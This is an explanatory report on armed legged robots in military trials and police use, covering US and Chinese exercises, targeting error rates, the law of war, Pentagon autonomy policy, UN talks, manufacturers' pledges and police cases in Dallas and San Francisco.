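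Armed forces are moving towards having one person control several machines. In 2023 the US Marine Corps tested a system that let one person control up to four drones. *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones Is A Sign* (Trevithick, August 2026) describes US Army tests of Bradley armoured vehicles that carry swarms of small ground robots for scouting and attack.

Chinese military writing leaves more open whether a human must approve each shot. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a PLA Marine brigade commander, Wang Rui, as saying that using deadly force still requires human approval. It also quotes the PLA's formula of "human-set intent, machine-executed operations", under which commanders set goals and limits and machines carry out the tasks. That formula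 could apply whether or not a human approves each shot. Baptista found a July 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper that discussed letting humanoids fire on a living target that a human had verified. Verifying a target is not the same as approving the shot, because the person may surrender between the two.

### American trials

The 2021 rifle appeared at a trade show. According to a product card, it could fire precisely at up to 1,200 metres, but Ghost Robotics told TWZ that it had not supplied the card.

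U.S. Marines fired a rocket from a quadruped robot on 9 September 2023 at their desert training base at Twentynine Palms, California. The weapon was an M72, a light anti-tank rocket that a soldier normally fires from the shoulder. Corporal Estefany Espinosa Mendez, a network administrator, controlled the robot (Marty, 2023, *U.S. Marines test fire the M72 LAW with a Robotic Goat*). The launcher had a remote trigger so that "the Marine could be behind cover", First Lieutenant Aaron Safadi said (Bray, 2023, *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center*). The test showed that the robot could fire the rocket, but the Marines did not report what the rocket hit.

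By May 2024, the Marine special operations command had two Vision 60 robots armed with SENTRY rifles. Onyx, which sells SENTRY, said the robots were working in tunnels and guarding perimeters. The command replied that it was evaluating them and "not fielding this capability at this time", and that weapons were only one of many possible payloads. The command is the better source, since Onyx had a product to sell.

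By July 2023, the Army was exploring arming the Vision 60 robot with a rifle, according to Janes. In summer 2024, it took an armed Vision 60 to Fort Drum, New York, for a live-fire exercise against drones. The robot carried the rifle on a small turret with a large sight, and people appeared to control the gun from tablets. TWZ thought some automated targeting would be highly preferable for shooting at drones. The Army did not say how many drones the gun hit, if any.

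The same turret, or one very like it, went to a test centre in Saudi Arabia that September. According to a corrected report by Military.com, *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024), the gun engaged several static targets on the ground, and the Army did not test it against drones there, contrary to early reports. There is therefore very little evidence that an armed quadruped can shoot down a drone.

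The nearest thing to a purchase is a research contract for CODiAQ, a quadruped with a grenade launcher or shotgun that Skyborne Technologies (2025) developed with Pentagon funding. One person operates it with a handheld controller, and software helps to recognise targets. The $6.5 million contract covers 14 robots and 28 weapons, and the Pentagon planned to train troops with live ammunition in October 2026, according to HeliOps. The contract works out at about $464,000 per robot, including two weapons and two years of support. Militarnyi's *U.S. Special Operations Forces to Test CODiAQ Assault Robot Dog* describes the system as still at an early stage.

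### Chinese exercises

The PLA has shown armed quadrupeds far more often than American forces have. In May 2024 it took two robot dogs, weighing about 15 kg and 50 kg, to an exercise with Cambodia, according to Janes. Military.com reported that the PLA showed one with an assault rifle. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) lists later exercises, most of them near the Indian border.

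| Date | Place or unit | Weapon | What the robots did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Cambodia | Assault rifle | Broke into positions alongside infantry |
| March 2025 | Southern Xinjiang | Assault rifle | Fought while unarmed robots scouted and carried supplies |
| July 2025 | 76th Group Army | Rifles | Attacked with drones and tanks |
| October 2025 | Landing exercise aimed at Taiwan | Rifles and rocket launchers | Led the assault |
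| December 2025 | Tibet, above 4,300 m | Not specified | Scouted, cleared mines, attacked and carried medical supplies |
| February 2026 | 77th Group Army | Assault rifles | Moved with drones and ground troops |
| April 2026 | Tibet | Loudspeaker-like acoustic weapon | Drove hidden people into the open |

None of these accounts gives a hit rate or identifies who fired. Younten concludes that the PLA has made the robots standard across its forces facing India, but the evidence is mainly one to three exercises for each large formation, as shown by Chinese state media and official accounts. This shows sustained interest but doesn't establish standard use. Younten also cites research finding that many PLA units lack the confidence and technical skill to use autonomous systems in real operations.

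Udinmwen made the most specific claim, identifying the armed robot in the June 2026 exercise with Mongolia as Unitree's AS2-W. Udinmwen placed the exercise in Mongolia, but it took place in Inner Mongolia, a region of China, from 30 May to 6 June, according to a defence ministry briefing reported in *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联训提升联合遂行任务能力* (杜, 孙 and colleagues, 2026). In some of the attack training, troops used lasers instead of bullets.

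The final day of the joint training was a live-fire exercise. Drones and "robot wolves", the PLA's name for its armed quadrupeds, gave covering fire while a team of Chinese and Mongolian snipers moved into position, according to the PLA newspaper's report *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联合训练见闻* (杜 and 王, 2026). CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (2026) also says that troops used the armed robots for reconnaissance and assault. Covering fire is a modest test of a gun because it can keep the enemy's heads down without hitting anyone. Such fire doesn't need to be accurate, so it would be dangerous to bystanders in a town.

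### What can go wrong

No maker of these systems has published how often its software misidentifies people. Even a good error rate can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people in view are fighters. If *F* is the number of fighters, *C* the number of civilians, *h* the chance that the software flags a fighter and *a* the chance that it flags a civilian, then

share of alerts that are correct = hF / (hF + aC)

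Suppose the software flags 95% of fighters (*h*) and wrongly flags 5% of civilians (*a*). In a street with two fighters and 100 civilians, it raises about seven alerts, of which five are for civilians, so only 28% of its alerts are correct. In a trench with 20 fighters and two civilians, more than 99% of its alerts are correct. Software that detects people but can't tell fighters from civilians would flag all 102 people in the street, and only 2% of its alerts would be correct. These results can get worse in poor conditions. Singleton and colleagues note that smoke, fog and laser dazzlers degrade lidar and cameras.

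The trench example also shows how operators could come to trust the robot too much. An operator who has seen 200 correct alerts in a row has little reason to study the next one, and may still approve alerts without careful checks when the unit moves into a village. Wang Rui warned that relying too much on automation creates new risks when robots meet conditions outside their design limits. This is a commander's judgement, and none of the published trials tested how often operators approve a bad target. A useful trial would mix false alerts with real ones and count the operators' mistakes.

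Lost control links are better documented because they affect nearly all ground robots. Ukrainian crews need backup radios and relays to keep control of theirs. According to Singleton and colleagues, PLA robots rely on wireless links and satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or spoof, and Chinese developers are reportedly working on more autonomous modes. More autonomy would keep a robot useful under jamming, but it would also remove human control of the gun when nobody can monitor it.

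Recoil is a smaller problem than accuracy. A 9 g bullet that leaves a rifle at 800 metres per second would push a free-standing 51 kg Vision 60 back at about 0.14 metres per second, and the gas behind the bullet would add somewhat to this. A 15 kg robot would move at nearly half a metre per second, so repeated shots would disturb it much more. At 1,200 metres, the range on the 2021 product card, an aiming error of a tenth of a degree moves the shot by about two metres, so a robot would have to stand very still. The published tests provide little evidence about shooting on rough ground. The Marines fired their rocket from a small sandbagged shelter on a firing range, according to Popular Science's *The Marines used a 'robotic goat' to fire a rocket-propelled grenade*, and the Army's gun in Saudi Arabia had stationary targets.

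An enemy could also capture an armed robot. Light weapons can disable one, and a robot that falls or loses contact with its operator may leave a loaded gun on the ground. No report on these trials describes an enemy using a captured robot dog against its former owners. There is evidence that different armies can end up with the same type of robot. TWZ's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* found that the Marines' robot resembled a Chinese commercial model that had appeared with weapons in Russia. A soldier who captured a familiar commercial model might be able to get spare parts and instructions for it, whether or not it could be hacked.

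### Should armies arm them?

Supporters argue mainly that an armed robot can go into danger ahead of soldiers. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at UCLA, told Baptista that an army can treat a robot as expendable when its loss spares a person's life. The best evidence is an armed robot that reportedly held a Ukrainian position for 45 days, but it ran on wheels or tracks, and no legged robot has a comparable record.

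A second argument is that an operator can afford to wait. Suppose a soldier sees a man turn round with something in his hand. If the soldier weighs both lives, it makes sense to shoot when

p · q · V > (1 − p) · H

Here *p* is the chance that the man is about to attack, *q* the chance that waiting would then get the soldier killed, *V* the value of the soldier's life and *H* the value of the man's life if he is harmless. If both lives are valued at $10 million and *q* is one half, the soldier should shoot once *p* passes 67%. If a $165,000 robot takes the soldier's place, *V* is only the price of the robot, and the threshold rises to more than 99%.

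This is a strong argument, but it holds only if the operator cares about the stranger and nobody is behind the robot. If a squad is following it up the stairs, the soldiers' lives are at stake again. The argument also applies to a robot without a gun. The man in Barnstable shot an unarmed Spot three times, and police still took him alive. No army has published data showing that operators of armed robots wait longer or kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

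Opponents worry that leaders will use force more often if they lose no soldiers. Singleton and colleagues argue that shifting danger to machines could make using force seem less politically damaging, including against Taiwan. They also expect machines to speed up fighting, which would leave less time for decisions. Commanders could therefore have less time to decide even if robots give their operators more. Younten fears that a robot dog might open fire on an Indian patrol in the Himalayas, where India and China have no agreement on such weapons.

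Both studies base this inference on doctrine, exercises and past border clashes, and neither includes a case in which robots led a government to use force it would otherwise have avoided. The foundation also favours a tougher American policy towards China, so its reading of Chinese intentions deserves some caution. The nearest precedent is the armed drone. The United States used drones for years to strike targets in Pakistan and Yemen, where it had few troops. Those strikes are consistent with the worry, but some may have replaced raids or attacks by piloted aircraft.

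The worry also depends on armed robots being cheap, and some are much cheaper than others. Unitree launched its Go2 at $1,600, according to Martina, while a CODiAQ with its weapons and support costs nearly 300 times as much. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, notes that many American ground robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. An army with 14 expensive robots can't easily afford to lose them, so having them is unlikely to make it start a fight, but an army with thousands of cheap ones might take more risks. China is better placed than the United States to build a large force of cheap robots.

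## The rules for armed robots in war

No treaty deals specifically with armed robots, so they fall under the same law of war as any other weapon. Most of the relevant rules come from the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded them. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. These rules bind people and governments. A robot cannot commit a crime, so after an unlawful shooting a court would look for the person responsible.

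### A man with his hands up

Suppose a platoon sends an armed quadruped into a building held by enemy fighters. In an upstairs room a man drops his rifle and raises his hands. A family is hiding next door.

The first rule is distinction, the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Nobody may aim at the family, and in case of doubt soldiers must treat a person as a civilian. The man was a lawful target a moment ago, but once he clearly shows that he is surrendering, and does not fight on or try to escape, shooting him is a war crime. The robot's software would therefore have to recognise a change of intention, shown by a gesture, a white cloth or a shout in another language. The law also protects a fighter who is too badly wounded to fight, even if he makes no sign. Software trained to look for rifles might flag the man because his rifle is lying at his feet.

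Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that more data will not enable autonomous weapons to infer intent as soldiers do, because software only matches patterns. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, thinks such weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude but not in close combat on the ground. The main example is Ramos's own mistake in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software able to spot contradictions might have helped. The story is a good argument for software that advises a person, but it doesn't show that people make fewer mistakes than software would.

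The second duty is to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, and must call off an attack if it turns out not to be. If an operator approves a shot on video that is half a second old, and the command takes another half second to reach the gun, a man seen holding a rifle could have dropped it by the time the gun fires. If the operator could not have known this, the shot is probably not a crime. But a commander who knows about the delay has to plan for it, for example by having the robot call on people to surrender and wait before anyone approves a shot.

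Robots also make more precautions feasible. An operator can safely wait where a soldier in the doorway can't, so an army that sends a robot arguably has a legal duty to wait longer before firing. A quadruped can't search or guard a prisoner, but it could tell him to walk out to soldiers. According to Zelensky, Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robots and drones in April 2026, which suggests that this can work.

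Proportionality protects the family by forbidding an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If another fighter is shooting through the wall from the family's room, a grenade might kill everyone in the room. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains, but a commander who fires to save a $165,000 robot has a much weaker case than one who fires to save a squad. Software could estimate the blast, but the military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the battle, which a robot in one room can't see. Proportionality does not apply to the man who has surrendered, because no military advantage can justify shooting him.

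The last rule is command responsibility. Commanders are guilty of crimes they order, and also of crimes by their troops that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The second part assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a robot can't commit a crime. If the operator saw the raised hands and approved the shot anyway, the operator is guilty. If the commander knew that the gun didn't recognize raised hands and sent it in, the commander is guilty. The case is harder if the gun had passed its tests and everyone trusted it, but it misread the man. Then possibly nobody is guilty of a crime, although the state may still owe compensation.

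Critics call this an accountability gap. Soldiers' honest mistakes also often go unpunished, so the gap is not unique to robots. But unlike a soldier's mistake, which happens once, a software fault is present in every robot that runs the same software.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build these weapons so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, although The Next Web reports that it does. That phrase does not appear in the directive, which sets out how officials can approve weapons that pick their own targets. When the Pentagon released the revision, Michael Horowitz, who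 ran its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The directive classifies a weapon by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find them, track them and time the shot. A weapon that selects its own targets is *autonomous*, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The table applies these definitions to a quadruped.

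| Quadruped | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries only cameras | Outside the directive | No |
| Software aims, a person selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, a person can stop it | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| Shoots at people, a person can stop it | Autonomous, supervised | Yes |
| Shoots at people, nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

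The review takes place before formal development starts and again before troops get the weapon for operational use. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry it out. They check that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and that it has passed a legal review. If the weapon can't keep to the time and area limits, it must stop or request input from an operator. The directive does not mention surrender, which would come under the legal review and the general duty to follow the law of war.

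So the Pentagon could lawfully send a robot into the building to choose its own targets if it had six signatures from four officials, two of whom sit on both panels. The review is an obstacle, but a company can avoid it by keeping a person in charge of selecting targets. Makers therefore have a reason to build in a human in the loop, even though the directive doesn't require one.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when a military need is urgent, and much of the ground robot fleet in Iraq and Afghanistan came through urgent purchases. The second review also applies only to operational use, and all American trials of armed quadrupeds so far have been tests, exercises or experiments. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the process. Outsiders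 therefore can't tell whether any armed ground robot has.

The directive also binds only the Pentagon. It does not cover the CIA, border agencies or police, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*.

The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. That gives the Pentagon flexibility, because a gun that has two seconds to stop a missile needs a different level of human judgment from one used in a stairwell. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. The vagueness is also useful in diplomacy. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described the phrase as central to the American position in UN talks and noted that the wording had not changed since 2012.

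### The 90-day rewrite

The directive did not change in 2025, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the military's use of AI. The memo seems to have left the directive's human judgment requirement in place. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement, but Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported months later that the directive still contained it and that Hegseth's order only implied a reassessment of earlier limits.

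The bigger change came on 5 June, when President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and requires AI systems to be controllable, but its main aim is faster adoption, and it does not repeat the phrase about human judgment.

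Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the pace. He warned Hegseth that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. That would be a particular risk for armed robots guarding bases abroad.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put the human judgment rule into law. The bill would also require a way to stop each weapon and a record of how it selected its targets. After a shooting like the one in the upstairs room, investigators could use that record to check whether the software had registered the raised hands. The same bill urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the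 Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate's text might not become law.

A rewrite of the directive might also change what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system. Under the 2023 text, a robot dog with only a camera falls outside the directive, even if it finds the target for a drone that then attacks. This gap is worth closing because military quadrupeds mostly do scouting.

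### The talks in Geneva

In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions create no legal obligations. States have been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Instead, they told a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding (Nzuzi Esengo, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The overnight session ended just before 5 am, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report (*UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons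 Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026).

Nzuzi Esengo reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty bans. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Russia is partly right, because existing law fully protects a man who is surrendering. But a treaty could settle how much a person must know, and how recent that knowledge must be, before a machine fires at him, which the existing rules leave open.

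China has presented itself as more open to a ban, but only on narrowly defined weapons. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it described weapons that, among other features, cannot be stopped once they start and can learn to act beyond human expectations. A ban on those terms would exempt any robot with a working off switch. In 2022 China proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. Its armed quadrupeds would almost certainly count as acceptable.

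Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, and hoped to negotiate one within a year. They argued that the law of war was not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests firm backing, but Nzuzi Esengo describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, so the number of firm supporters is unclear. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant countries are ones that have the technology, which makes their opposition matter more than their number suggests.

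Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a deadline and an instruction to produce a text, but any party can still block it in 2028.

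In 1995 the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But few armies thought they needed such lasers, whereas several already have robots with guns. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither.

Stop Killer Robots particularly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would prohibit a robot that chooses whom to shoot in a building but allow one that shoots down drones. Directive 3000.09 also treats these two robots differently, but only in whether senior officials must approve them.

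### What the makers promised

Some robot makers have set limits of their own. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to put weapons on their robots or help others do so, to review customers' plans when possible, and to look into technical features that would reduce the risk. They did not object to the weapons that governments already used. Ghost Robotics, whose quadrupeds have carried most of the American guns, did not sign. Foundation instead promises that a person will keep the final say over its Phantom humanoid's use of lethal force.

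In August 2026 Martina reported that Chinese state television had shown an armed Unitree robot with PLA troops. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military when similar footage appeared in 2024. That could be true, because Unitree sells many robots through distributors and the PLA could buy one through a university or an online shop. The US Marines fired their rocket in 2023 from a robot that resembled a Chinese commercial model, so the problem is not limited to China. The footage shows that the pledge failed to keep weapons off Unitree's robots, but it does not show that Unitree broke the pledge.

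A seller has several ways to enforce such a promise, and all of them are weak:

| What the seller can do | How a buyer gets round it |
|---|---|
| Check customers | Buy through a distributor or second-hand |
| Forbid weapons in the contract | Ignore it, if the buyer is an army no court will restrain |
| Block weapons in software | Fit a gun with its own radio trigger |
| Refuse repairs and updates | Copy parts or take them from other robots |
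| Disable the robot remotely | Keep it offline |

Makers could develop the software block further than the other options, but a robot that senses a 5 kg load on its back can't tell whether it is a rifle or a camera. Remote disabling would work best on robots that need a regular connection to the maker, which armies reasonably avoid because an enemy might also find a way to disable them.

Governments may not let sellers keep that switch either. NSPM-11 requires American agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and a robot's control software could well count as such a system. Early in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. A robot maker that tried to enforce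 the 2022 pledge against its own country's army could face similar pressure, and a Chinese company would find it even harder to refuse.

Exported armed robots are even harder to control. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that the United States loses exclusive control over autonomous weapons once they leave the country. The same is true of unarmed robot dogs, which buyers can arm later and which export officials have less reason to stop.

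## Police surveillance and force by robot, and the limits on them

An American police officer who sends a robot into a house has to follow the Constitution's limits on searches and force, which judges worked out with human officers in mind, and a few state and city rules. The law of war and the Pentagon's directive do not apply. Surveillance is an issue on every call-out because police robots always carry cameras. They rarely carry weapons, so very few call-outs raise questions about force.

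### What a robot records

The depth cameras and lidar that guide a quadruped can also map the places it visits, so a robot that has searched a flat could give the police a floor plan as well as a video. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023), a legal study, lists zoom and thermal cameras, microphones and radar among the sensors police robots can carry. Some robots read number plates or recognise faces. Chinese patrol robots compare faces with a database of suspects, and police in Singapore have used robots to enforce smoking bans.

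A fixed camera films one place, and people can learn where it is. Drones cover more ground but soon have to land, and most can't open a door. An officer can go almost anywhere a robot can, but forgets most of the people on the street. A patrolling robot moves around like an officer and can store everything it films. But the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school that Friedman founded, points out that most ground robots are too conspicuous for stealthy surveillance.

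How much the records reveal about one person depends mainly on how long the police keep them. Suppose patrol robots read number plates and have a 10% chance of passing a particular car each day. If the police delete the records after 30 days, they will have about three sightings of the car at any time. If they keep them for five years, they will have about 180, which could be enough to show where the driver works, prays and sees a doctor.

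New York's police keep no recordings from their robots. In San Francisco, the city's rules for surveillance equipment cover robots with cameras or microphones, according to the police department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*. Isaacs and colleagues complain that police forces often don't disclose how long they keep data, and that many states with laws on police drones don't specify this either.

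The public benefit of robot patrols is also unclear. Knightscope, which makes a wheeled patrol robot called the K5, claimed that its robots cut crime reports by 46% in Huntington Park, California. The city's police chief admitted that there were few examples of the robot leading to arrests, though it had helped to investigate people who tipped it over or vandalised it.

For now, police get much more video from drones than from ground robots. San Francisco's police used drones about 1,122 times in the first eight months of 2025, including training flights. They used ground robots only seven times outside training all year, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). All seven uses involved ThrowBots, small robots that an officer can throw through a window.

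### Searching a home

American police normally need a judge's warrant to enter a house where they suspect someone is keeping stolen goods, if nobody is in danger. The Supreme Court has not ruled on a case involving a police robot, but its rulings on other kinds of search suggest how it would.

| What the police do | Warrant needed? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Send a robot through the front door | Yes | It is an entry into a home |
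| Point a robot's thermal camera at the walls from the street | Yes | A 2001 ruling on thermal imaging |
| Walk a robot with a drug sensor on to the porch | Probably | A 2013 ruling on a live drug-sniffing dog |
| Film the front of the house from the pavement | No | Any passer-by can see it |
| Fly a low drone over the back garden | Unsettled | A 1986 ruling allowed it from an aeroplane |
| Follow the man around town for weeks | Unsettled | A 2018 ruling protected long-term phone location records |

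The protection against thermal cameras may weaken because the 2001 ruling covered devices that the public did not generally use, and people can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

Police don't need a warrant in an emergency, and most of the call-outs on which they have used robot dogs were emergencies. In Barnstable, for example, the man had already fired at officers. But a robot can make an emergency less urgent, because officers who can look inside without going in may have time to phone a judge for a warrant. The Policing Project wants the law to require a warrant for a robot whenever an officer would need one, with the same exceptions.

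The rules for officers don't always suit robots, though. After arresting someone at home, officers may quickly check other rooms for people who might attack them. They may also pat down a person they have stopped if they suspect a weapon. Isaacs and colleagues argue that both powers exist largely to protect officers, so there is less reason to give them to a robot whose operator is outside. They suggest allowing the check of other rooms only when police have reason to think someone else is there. But officers usually follow the robot in, which puts them in danger again.

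Even when police have a warrant, a robot can frighten people who have never seen one. The Policing Project would let police use one in a warrant search only if they had a specific reason, such as a known hazard, and recorded it beforehand. San Francisco's practice is hard to judge by that standard. Its police used ThrowBots 48 times in 2023 for critical incidents and search warrants, according to 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024). The 2025 report describes the seven uses in a single sentence, without stating how many were warrant searches or why the total had fallen so much.

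### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed four Dallas police officers and a transit officer at the end of a rally against police shootings. He then holed up in a community college. A hallway about 13 metres long separated him from police negotiators, and investigators later collected 118 shell casings from it, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

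After a standoff of several hours, officers sent in a bomb disposal robot carrying about a pound (450 g) of C4 explosive and detonated it near him. It was the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. David Brown, the police chief, said negotiations had failed, according to the Texas radio station KFYO. More than a year later a grand jury declined to charge the officers.

Police had adapted an ordinary remote-controlled robot for the purpose. Any department with a bomb squad and explosives could do the same, so a ban on buying armed robots would not have prevented it.

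Brown had a strong case. Johnson had killed five people, and an officer who walked down that hallway would probably have been shot at. But police are normally allowed to kill only to stop a serious threat, and with the robot, nobody had to walk down the hallway. Brown's case therefore depends on whether officers could have safely contained Johnson for another night. The police refused requests from the Associated Press and others for transcripts of the negotiations, citing the open investigation. Brown later wrote about the decision in an autobiography, but deliberately did not look at the investigative file.

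### San Francisco, 2022

Six years later, San Francisco's police asked for written permission to do something similar. A 2021 California law, AB 481, had required police forces to list their military-style equipment and get approval for how they use it. The department had 17 robots, bought between 2010 and 2017, and had never written down whether it could use them to apply force.

The San Francisco Police Department's draft policy allowed deadly force by robot when lives were at imminent risk and no other kind of force would work as well. The police said they had no plans to fit robots with guns, but wanted the option of using a robot to carry an explosive charge into a building to reach, disorient or incapacitate a violent person. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could approve such use, according to the department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled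 Robots* (2022). On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved the policy by 8 votes to 3.

Dozens of people protested outside City Hall the following Monday, and on 6 December the board reversed itself. It banned deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to a committee, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press report. That report describes the vote as unanimous, but San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) puts it at 8 to 3. Both may be right if the board voted 8 to 3 on the ban and then unanimously for the wider equipment policy that contained it.

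Under the department's policy, robots still "will not be used as a deadly force option". The police were allowed to use robots that can kill for only a week in 2022, though 48 Hills wrote in 2024 that they had that right. The department said in 2024 that it would look into buying a Spot. By January 2026 it planned to buy new robots only if its existing ones broke down.

The ban applies only to deadly force by ground robots. It doesn't cover drones or the use of pepper spray, Tasers or rubber bullets, as EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) has pointed out. It also doesn't restrict what the robots can carry, and the department's 2025 inventory includes two disruptors attached to a robot. Bomb squads have legitimate uses for disruptors, but with this equipment on hand, only the written rule prevents a repeat of the Dallas killing.

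Oakland's police had a similar debate at about the same time. They wanted robots armed with shotguns, but after public opposition they settled for robots with pepper spray.

### Time and distance

Supporters of police robots argue that they give officers more time and distance. According to Isaacs and colleagues, supporters also argue that fear impairs the judgment of an officer close to an armed person, and that a robot might get close enough to use a Taser on someone an officer couldn't safely approach.

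Police in Chula Vista, California, sent a drone to a report of a man waving a gun. The operator saw that the gun was a cigarette lighter and told the officers who were on their way. In this case, as in nearly all the examples of robots buying time, the robot helped because it had a camera, not a weapon.

The case for letting a robot kill is much narrower. If the suspect threatens only the police, the robot has already taken them out of danger, and they can wait. Isaacs and colleagues similarly argue that a suspect shooting at a police robot hardly justifies shooting back. The case for deadly force is stronger when the suspect threatens other people, as in the mass shootings that William Scott, then San Francisco's police chief, had in mind. But many of those end within minutes, before a bomb squad could arrive and prepare a robot, and an explosive is a poor weapon near hostages. That leaves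 cases like Dallas, in which a gunman is alone and still a danger to the public, and police can't contain him. The Robot Report quotes Rafael Mandelman, a supervisor who defended the policy, as saying that it applied only in "extremely limited situations", which seems right.

Critics doubt that the limits would last. EFF argued before the vote that police use equipment bought for extreme cases in increasingly ordinary ones, and pointed to military-grade drones flying over protests. San Francisco's rules are a milder example, since they allow robots for "criminal apprehensions" as well as emergencies.

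Critics also worry that an operator will find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen than a person in the room. Several officers watching the same video may each feel less responsible for the decision, or they may calm one another. Isaacs and colleagues say this needs more study. The single case in Dallas can't show which effect is stronger.

A weapon on a robot could also misfire, or a hacker could take control of it. The Policing Project argues that such an accident would hurt supporters of police robots too, because the public might turn against unarmed robots used for search and rescue.

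### California's equipment law

California's AB 481 is the strongest US control on police robots that has a record to examine. It counts any remotely piloted ground vehicle as military equipment, so it covers even an unarmed Spot, according to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024). A police force needs approval from the elected body that oversees it before it seeks money for a robot, borrows one or accepts one as a gift. The Los Angeles City Council therefore had to vote on whether its police could accept a donated robot dog.

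The overseers may approve a robot only if they find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, that the policy protects civil liberties, and that any purchase is cost-effective. The police must also have followed the rules in the past or corrected their breaches. Each year the police must publish a report and hold a public meeting. If a type of equipment has not met the standards, the overseers must withdraw approval or change the policy.

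The law forced San Francisco and Oakland to debate armed robots in public before police had any, and San Francisco's policy went through 11 hearings. In Dallas, the public learned about the idea after the explosion.

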